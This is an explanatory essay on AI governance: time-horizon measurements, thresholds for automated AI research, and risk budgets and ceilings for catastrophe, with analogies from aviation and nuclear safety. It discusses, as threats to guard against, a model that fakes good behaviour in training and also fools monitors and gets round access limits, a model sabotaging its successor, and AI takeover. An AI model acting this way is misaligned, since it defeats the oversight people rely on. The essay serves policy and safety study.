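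The best measure of progress towards these lines is the time horizon, developed by the research organisation METR. METR times skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. That length was about an hour in March 2025. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, published on 20 November 2026, reported horizons of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks and a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

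At that rate, the horizon grows tenfold in a year and would pass a 40-hour working week in about January 2027. Clymer and colleagues projected in 2025 that AI might reach this point by early 2027, so their forecast is holding up well. But the METR tasks have answers that a program can check, and AI is best at that kind of work. A model that fails half the time also still needs supervision. METR finds that models are also improving at work that is hard to score, though nobody can measure that progress as precisely.

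GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released that reaches High for self-improvement, the level below Critical in the company's framework. A model is High if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. Critical would mean fully automated research, shown for example by AI producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustaining that pace for several months. A company that waited for that sign would learn of the acceleration months after it began.

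IFP finds good evidence that AI is taking over more of the research, but less evidence that this is speeding up progress. In one project on an open problem in AI safety, Anthropic's models improved performance by 97%, while two human researchers with a similar amount of time improved it by 23%. Leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic expect full automation by 2028, while a simple METR forecast has more than 99% of research tasks automated in 2032. Anthropic's tests suggested that its Mythos models had started a faster trend. Epoch AI's index showed no speed-up as of August 2026. Claude Fable 5.2 scored above the index's trend in November, but one model is not enough to prove a lasting acceleration.

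The case for a change in kind rests mostly on theory. If automated research accelerates itself, there is a real threshold, even if nobody notices it at the time. If the acceleration fades, capabilities might still grow at about today's rate even if AI did nearly all the research. The two outcomes would look similar until late in the process, because AI takes over a growing share of the work in both.

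IFP suggests agreeing now on what to do if automated AI research reaches a dangerous level. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to help build the means to "pace" automated AI development. IFP would turn this request into a conditional rule. Experts would specify which kinds of automated research pose severe risks and at what level. If a company passed that level, the government would encourage it to move chips and staff from that research to safety work or to putting existing AI to use. Under this rule, AI progress could still be much faster than it is today.

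People who doubt that an acceleration will happen should find such a rule easier to accept than a pause, because they expect the rule never to apply. Someone would still have to recognize that the threshold was approaching. The companies hold most of the data needed to do that, so IFP's first recommendation is that they publish it.

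## Budgets for the probability of catastrophe

A *risk budget* would limit the probability of catastrophe directly, whereas a red line limits what a model can do. Somebody would set the highest total probability that society should accept, and companies, projects or months would each use up part of it. This avoids a basic problem with compute budgets, because probability does accumulate: each month of dangerous work raises the overall chance of a catastrophe. But regulators have no instrument for measuring that probability, whereas they can count FLOP.

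### How monthly risks add up

The unit is the *hazard*, the chance that a catastrophe happens in a given month if it has not happened before. Adding up monthly percentages can't give the total probability, because 1% a month would pass 100% after 101 months. The chances of survival multiply instead. A month with a hazard of h leaves a survival chance of e^(−h), where e is about 2.718, and multiplying all the months together gives:

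probability of catastrophe = 1 − e^(−H)

H is the sum of the monthly hazards. A hazard of 1% a month for a year gives an H of 0.12 and a probability of catastrophe of about 11%. An H of 0.51 gives a probability of 40%, and an H of 1.39 gives 75%.

Hazards from several companies add up in the same way, so a regulator could treat H as an allowance and divide it among them. A company that halved its hazard could work for twice as long on the same share. A hazard of 0.01 counts the same whichever company creates it, much as a tonne of carbon dioxide does.

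The sum is correct only if assessors keep revising their estimates. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a company's models are secretly hostile, which would make the hazard 20% a month, and a 90% chance that they are harmless. An assessor would rightly put the hazard at about 2% a month at first. Repeating that figure for 17 months gives an H of 0.34 and a 29% chance of catastrophe. But the true chance can't exceed 10%, since nothing happens if the models are harmless. Each month without a catastrophe makes it more likely that they are harmless, so the assessor should lower the estimated hazard.

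### Reactors, airliners and rockets

Some industries already work to numerical limits on the chance of disaster. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission aims to keep each reactor's chance of core damage below 1 in 10,000 per year. In American aviation, failures that would prevent a plane from flying on and landing safely should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) converts this to one catastrophe in 114,155 years of continuous flying.

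Nobody can test an airliner for a billion hours, so engineers calculate the figure from the failure rates of its parts. They draw *fault trees*, which work backwards from a disaster to the combinations of failures that could cause it, and *event trees*, which work forwards from a single failure to its possible consequences. Suppose a plane becomes uncontrollable only if three hydraulic systems fail in the same hour, and each fails on average once in 1,000 hours. If the failures are independent, all three will fail in the same hour once in a billion hours (1,000 × 1,000 × 1,000).

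The calculation is wrong when one event can disable several systems. In 1989 an engine on a United Airlines DC-10 burst and disabled all three of the plane's hydraulic systems. If such an event happened once in ten million hours, the risk would be a hundred times the limit, however reliable each system was on its own.

Nuclear engineers face the same problem, and their industry's record shows how far actual accident rates can be from safety goals. Power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years worldwide, and five have had major meltdowns: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. That is about one meltdown per 4,000 reactor-years, two and a half times the rate in the American goal, though most of the world's reactors were never subject to that goal. Regulators could at least compare the goal with the actual rate, and engineers could learn from each accident.

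Even with good data, regulators disagree about how much risk to allow. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites a survey of limits on accidents that kill 1,000 people. The limits ranged from a yearly chance of 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country. Many regulators seem to have copied their numbers from other industries, and few have compared costs and benefits systematically.

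British nuclear regulators consider a yearly risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. In many industries with two such limits, companies whose risk falls between them must keep reducing it until the cost of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

American rules for rocket launches are the closest thing to a pooled budget. Regulators once set separate limits of 30 in a million for flying debris, toxic gas and blast. They replaced these with a combined limit of 100 in a million, so a launch with an unusually high debris risk can now go ahead if its other risks are low enough.

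### Applying the idea to AI

A *risk threshold* for AI would specify a kind of harm and a likelihood. A company might have to show, for example, that releasing a model would not raise the yearly chance of a billion-dollar cyberattack by more than a tenth of a percentage point. Koessler and colleagues describe two ways to use such a threshold. A company could estimate the risk before each major decision and add safeguards if the estimate exceeded the threshold. Or it could use the threshold in advance to decide which capabilities require which safeguards, and then test for those capabilities.

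Koessler and colleagues mainly recommend setting capability thresholds this way, because capability tests are much more reliable than risk estimates. They want risk thresholds to inform decisions without determining them. A company that exceeded one might have to tell its board or a regulator, or bring in outside testers. Companies already have capability thresholds that trigger safeguards, but they have mostly based them on whether a skill could lead to a disaster rather than how likely it is to.

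Campos and colleagues, most of whom work at the French nonprofit SaferAI, call their version a budget. A developer may take on risk up to a total and divide it among capabilities. A developer that wanted to build a very good AI programmer might allot most of the risk to cyberattacks and leave little for biology. To compare the two, it would need a common unit of harm, such as deaths or dollars.

The company then translates each share into things it can measure. In an invented example from Campos and colleagues, a model that solves 60% of the tasks in a hacking benchmark needs a specified level of security to keep the yearly risk of $500 million in damage below 1%. Fixing any two of the benchmark score, the strength of the safeguards and the accepted risk determines the third. If the company can't make its safeguards strong enough, it has to stop development until it can.

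Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, would instead divide the budget by the source of the danger, among a system's data, hardware and models. They use the system's behaviour to infer how much each part contributes to the danger. Somebody would still have to specify what counts as harm and how much is acceptable.

### Four ways to slow down

The best-known proposal for a monthly limit comes from the group behind Plan A, which would cap the growth of chips and robots internationally. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, sets out four options that the American government could impose by itself:

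| Option | Example | What auditors would check |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | All compute serves outside customers | That no compute goes to improving models |
| Compute floors | At least 70% for outside customers and 25% for published safety research | How the company divides its compute |
| Older models for research | AI research uses only models trained at least nine months earlier | Which models help with research |
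| Risk ceiling | Less than 1% existential risk per company per month | The risk itself |

The safety research that counts toward the compute floors has to be public because regulators can't easily tell it apart from research that makes models more capable. A company that passed off capability research as safety research would be giving its discoveries to its rivals.

The authors think a risk ceiling would be best if governments could run it well. Several outside assessors, with the same access as employees, would estimate the danger from each company's work over a coming period, and the government would take a weighted average of their estimates. Unlike a compute rule, a risk ceiling would reward a company for using a safer but less efficient kind of model, or for withdrawing a model caught trying to sabotage its successor. It would also let companies move quickly when they had good evidence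 that it was safe.

The 1% figure comes from a hypothetical example about the period between AI that fully automates coding and AI that outperforms top experts at nearly all mental work. In it, this period would last 18 months at full speed and carry a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover. A risk ceiling could reduce that chance to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. With three leading companies, the average would be roughly 1% per company per month.

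Under the formula, three companies that each average a 1% risk a month for 17 months give an H of 3 × 0.01 × 17, or 0.51, which means a 40% chance of catastrophe. But a ceiling is likely to make the period longer. At the same average risk, 30 months would raise the chance to 59%. To keep it at 40% over 30 months, each company would have to average 0.57% a month.

| Total chance accepted | Time for three companies at 1% a month to use it up | Average per company if it must last 30 months |
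|---|---|---|
| 40% | 17 months | 0.57% a month |
| 10% | 3.5 months | 0.12% a month |
| 1% | 10 days | 0.011% a month |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2.4 hours | 0.00011% a month |

The AI Futures Project admits that its threshold of 1% a month is "enormously high" compared with aviation's. The hourly risk is almost 14,000 times the aviation limit, and an AI takeover would be far worse than a plane crash. If the catastrophe killed everybody, one company at 1% a month would expose each person to more than a thousand times the yearly risk that British nuclear regulators call unacceptable. The project offers 1% because it doubts that companies could get much lower during such rapid change.

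### A ceiling and a deadline

A government that limits the danger from AI may also need to limit how long it delays development. The AI Futures Project estimates that if American companies stopped developing AI, Chinese companies would need about a year to catch up. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, asks whether a regulator can promise both to keep the hazard below a maximum and to delay development by no more than 12 months.

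In Gan's model, a company divides its compute among customers, research that makes AI more capable, and safety research. Danger comes from running the current model and from advancing to a stronger one. Safety research produces knowledge that reduces both:

hazard = (danger of running the model + danger of advancing) × e^(−S)

Adding 0.69 to S, the stock of safety knowledge, halves the hazard of the current model and every later one. A pause removes the danger of advancing but not the danger from the existing model.

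The scenario uses the AI Futures Project's figures of 18 months and 75%. Three quarters of the danger comes in the last three months. Gan sets the ceiling at 0.0492 a month for the industry, or about 1.6% a month for each of three companies. Without any safety knowledge, just running the final model would carry a hazard of 2.82 a month, about 57 times the ceiling, which means a 94% chance of catastrophe within a month.

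Reducing a hazard 57-fold takes about 5.8 halvings. If the company put all its compute into safety research, each halving would take 2.9 months, and the whole reduction would take 17.2 months. The deadline allows 30 months, which is the 18 that development takes at full speed plus the 12 months of delay. But safety research might be less productive than Gan assumes. If it were less than 57% as productive, 30 months of nothing but safety research would be too short, and the company couldn't keep both promises under any policy.

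The company also has to develop the new models in that time. Gan's solution is to spend the first year only on safety research and then follow the original development path a year late. Compute quadruples in a year in the scenario, so development that would have taken half the supply takes an eighth of it a year later. The rest can go to safety research. This plan keeps both promises if safety research is at least 69% as productive as assumed. At exactly that level, the chance of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed.

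Customers get no service for 30 months and lose 13% of the value they would otherwise have received over five years. Better evidence about safety research would reduce this loss. If the regulator could be sure that the research was as productive as assumed, seven and a half months of preparation would give the same chance of catastrophe, about 8%, and customers would lose about 4% of the value.

The fall from 75% to 8% is not evidence that such a plan would work, because nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the chance of a takeover. Gan infers the effect from the AI Futures Project's guess that regulation could lower the risk from 75% to 40%, which he treats as the effect of a year-long pause. The project offered those numbers only as an example, and Gan calls the scenario's magnitudes "judgments, not estimates". The results also depend on early safety lessons remaining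 useful for much stronger models. In a version where half of that knowledge is lost, the plan needs safety research to be more productive than assumed.

Some of the reasoning holds under different guesses. If the danger at full speed were 10% instead of 75%, the matching ceiling would fall in proportion, and the 57% and 69% figures would stay the same. A strict ceiling would still require a minimum amount of safety knowledge, which takes time to produce.

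Gan's arithmetic also shows that a monthly ceiling is not a budget, because it can still allow a high total risk. If the industry stayed at the ceiling for all 30 months, H would be 1.48 and the chance of catastrophe 77%, slightly worse than going at full speed. The scenario's total is much lower only because the hazard stays well below the ceiling most of the time. A government that cares about the total would also have to limit the sum of the hazards.

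### Fixing the danger or fixing the date

In 1974 the economist Martin Weitzman compared two ways of controlling something like pollution when nobody knows how much it will cost to reduce. A tax fixes the price of each tonne but leaves the number of tonnes uncertain, while a quota fixes the number but leaves the cost uncertain. Gan sees the same contrast between a risk ceiling, which fixes the danger and lets the delay vary, and a compute rule, which does the reverse.

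In the scenario, the basic version of the ceiling requires exactly a year of delay if safety research is as productive as assumed. The delay grows to 25 months if the research is half as productive, and to 52 months if it is a quarter as productive. In either case, a rival who needed a year to catch up would overtake the company long before the delay ended. Under compute floors, the company would finish on the same date however productive the research was, but the chance of disaster would vary greatly.

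Slowing down can even raise the chance of catastrophe. If safety research achieved nothing, Gan's compute floors would raise it by 5.4 percentage points, because the company would spend longer running each dangerous model. Restricting research to older models would raise it by 16.8 points, because most of the delay would come late, when the models are most dangerous. An early pause would lower it by almost 5 points, because the company would have more compute when it resumed and would get through the dangerous stages faster. That last result assumes that rapid progress is no more dangerous per step than slow progress, which many safety researchers would dispute.

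Economists usually prefer to fix the quantity of something harmful when the damage rises steeply beyond some point. Human extinction is an extreme case of such damage, which favours a risk ceiling. But regulators can measure tonnes of pollution, whereas they would have to estimate the probability of catastrophe, and if they misjudged it, the ceiling would fix neither the actual risk nor the date. The ceiling might also not hold under pressure from a rival, since the AI Futures Project would consider relaxing it if China sped up.

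### Whether anyone can measure the probability

Published estimates of the danger vary widely. The AI Futures Project's example uses 75%. Samotsvety, a group of experienced forecasters, gave a 25% probability in 2022 for a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, and Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5 to 10%. In September 2026, CBS News published *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. A 75% probability converts to a hazard 27 times as large as a 5% probability does, a far wider spread than the TCRE's.

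Estimates differ partly because people are answering different questions. A takeover by 2100 is a different event from one during 18 months of unrestrained progress, and neither necessarily means extinction. Even within a single scheme, people would need to agree on what counts as a takeover. The AI Futures Project points out that it could be defined as happening when a chief executive can no longer switch off the company's own data centre, or only after a billion deaths. The first definition would leave governments time to act, but it is vaguer and harder to agree on.

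Experience would do little to show which estimate of the hazard is right. If the total hazard were 3% a month, the world would still have a 60% chance of getting through 17 months without a catastrophe. If it were 0.1%, the chance would be 98%. Seventeen months without a catastrophe would therefore be only about 1.6 times as likely under the lower estimate, which is weak evidence for choosing between figures that differ by a factor of 30. By then the industry might have used up its whole risk budget. Nobody can check probabilities for the end of human control against thousands of outcomes, as weather forecasters can with their daily forecasts.

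SaferAI's approach would build the estimate from smaller parts, as nuclear engineers do. Analysts would describe each step by which, say, a criminal group might use AI to install malicious software at a large company. Expert panels would judge how much a model that could do certain tasks would raise the odds of success at each step. Tests would then show which of those tasks real models can do. This approach should work best for crimes that already happen, where investigators know the usual steps and how often they succeed. Campos and colleagues concede that linking capabilities to risks in numbers "remains challenging" with current methods.

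An AI takeover has no such record, and the failures that would allow one may not be independent. A developer might train a model to behave well, monitor what it does and restrict its access to computers. If each safeguard failed one time in a hundred, all three would fail together one time in a million if their failures were independent. But a model clever enough to fake good behaviour in training might also fool the monitor and get around the restrictions, much as one burst engine disabled three hydraulic systems.

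### What outside reviewers found

The closest existing work to the proposed assessments comes from METR, the research organisation that measures time horizons. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined the danger from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. All four companies took part, which shows that outsiders can get some access. But the AI Futures Project notes that the report contains no numerical estimates of risk, which a ceiling would require.

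The headings of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) describe severe, undetected misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere as "very unlikely", and safeguards as "somewhat likely" to prevent any catastrophic harm from it. Reading these phrases as 1% and 70% gives a 0.3% chance of misalignment that the safeguards don't contain, while reading them as 10% and 55% gives 4.5%. Both readings are reasonable, but the company would meet a 1% limit only under the first.

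METR reviewed this part of the report in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. A regulator can't measure how much of a budget remains with methods that might give a low estimate whatever the danger. If the models were safe mostly because they were weak, the conclusion will also stop being valid as they improve.

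The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication, but it requested only minor changes, and Jurkovic and colleagues kept all their conclusions. Reviewers under a real risk ceiling would need more independence, because a high estimate could stop a company's work.

METR has also reviewed the sections of Anthropic's risk reports on AI automating research. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the February edition did not adequately support its conclusion that the catastrophic risk was very low. METR had much more access to private data when reviewing the August edition. The resulting *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that the risk from the models of mid-July was low,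 but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

These reviews suggest that outsiders can help judge whether a company's case is sound. They can spot weak arguments and missing evidence, and tell whether the danger is rising or falling. But nothing METR has published suggests that anyone can tell a risk of 0.5% a month from one of 2%.

### The case for rough numbers

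Defenders of risk thresholds reply that companies already accept some probability of disaster whenever they train or release a model, but without stating it. Koessler and colleagues argue that choosing a limit in advance makes it harder for a company to decide afterwards that whatever risk it found was acceptable. Measuring different dangers on one scale could also show, for instance, that a company was spending heavily to reduce a small risk from hacking while neglecting a larger biological one.

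Regulators require banks to hold more capital against riskier loans, although the risk weights are only estimates. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, proposes a similar risk score for models that AI companies use internally. The score would multiply a model's effective compute by its autonomy and its reach, each rated from 0 to 1. A model with half the autonomy and a tenth of the reach of the leading systems would count for 5% of its compute. Models with higher scores would need more testing, more audits or slower deployment. Mehta says the score is an estimate and can be useful for setting safeguards without matching the true level of danger.

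Banking also shows the danger of relying on rough risk scores. Banks had risk-weighted capital rules before the 2008 crisis, but many of the mortgage investments that later failed had carried low weights. The scores were better than treating every loan alike, but they encouraged banks to invest heavily in assets whose risks the rules underrated.

Rough numbers are most useful for comparisons. If assessors judge that one training plan is five times as dangerous as another, a company can choose the safer plan even if both estimates are ten times too high or too low. A budget requires more accurate estimates, because a tenfold underestimate would turn an intended 4% chance of catastrophe into a 34% chance. For now, it is sensible to use these estimates as Koessler and colleagues recommend, as one consideration in choosing safeguards and as a reason to look more closely.

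### Pressure on the assessors

A binding ceiling would give companies a strong reason to want low risk estimates. The AI Futures Project expects companies to press assessors to find their models safe, and thinks it would be hard to build an institution that could resist. With so little data, it would be difficult to catch an assessor who yielded to this pressure.

Koessler and colleagues suggest splitting the risk estimate among people who each see only one part. For a biological attack, separate assessors could judge how much AI helps with having the idea, getting the materials, growing the pathogen, preparing it and releasing it. No single person could control the result, but small biases in the same direction would compound. If all five assessors set their figures 20% too low, the combined estimate would fall by about two thirds.

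Averaging several overall estimates has a different weakness, which is that the result could depend more on the choice of assessors than on anything the company does. Suppose four assessors put a company's risk at 0.2% a month and a fifth puts it at 5%. The average is 1.16%, which breaks a 1% ceiling. Replacing the fifth with someone who agrees with the others would lower the average to 0.2%, far below the ceiling.

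Governments could abuse the system too. An official who disliked a company could choose assessors likely to give it a high score, and nobody could prove that the assessors were biased. Compute floors apply the same percentages to every company, so favouritism would be easier to expose. This is one reason the AI Futures Project would start with simpler rules and introduce risk ceilings only after more preparation.

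### Who agreed to the total

Koessler et al. and SaferAI both want regulators, not companies, to decide how much risk is acceptable, and SaferAI wants them to do so through a democratic process. No legislature has approved a 40% chance of losing control to AI, or even a 1% chance. Airline passengers accept a small risk for a benefit they want and can choose not to fly, whereas nobody could opt out of an AI takeover. A risk ceiling set by the United States would also determine the risk for billions of people who can't vote there.

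The AI Futures Project suggests basing the target on how much the United States could reduce the risk by itself, in case other countries do nothing, but doesn't claim 40% is acceptable. Governments chose the 2°C limit partly on similar grounds. A feasible target can be better than none, but calling it a budget may make it sound like a safe allowance. People who think even 1% is too much would ask why the work should go ahead at all.

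A risk budget is also easier to renew than a carbon budget, because emitted carbon dioxide stays in the air, while a risk that didn't come true leaves nothing behind. If the world survived 17 months and used up its 40%, stopping wouldn't undo the risk it had already taken, and companies could cite their clean record to ask for another 40%. Granting that request once would raise the total chance of catastrophe, as measured from the start, to 64%, and granting it twice would raise it to 78%.
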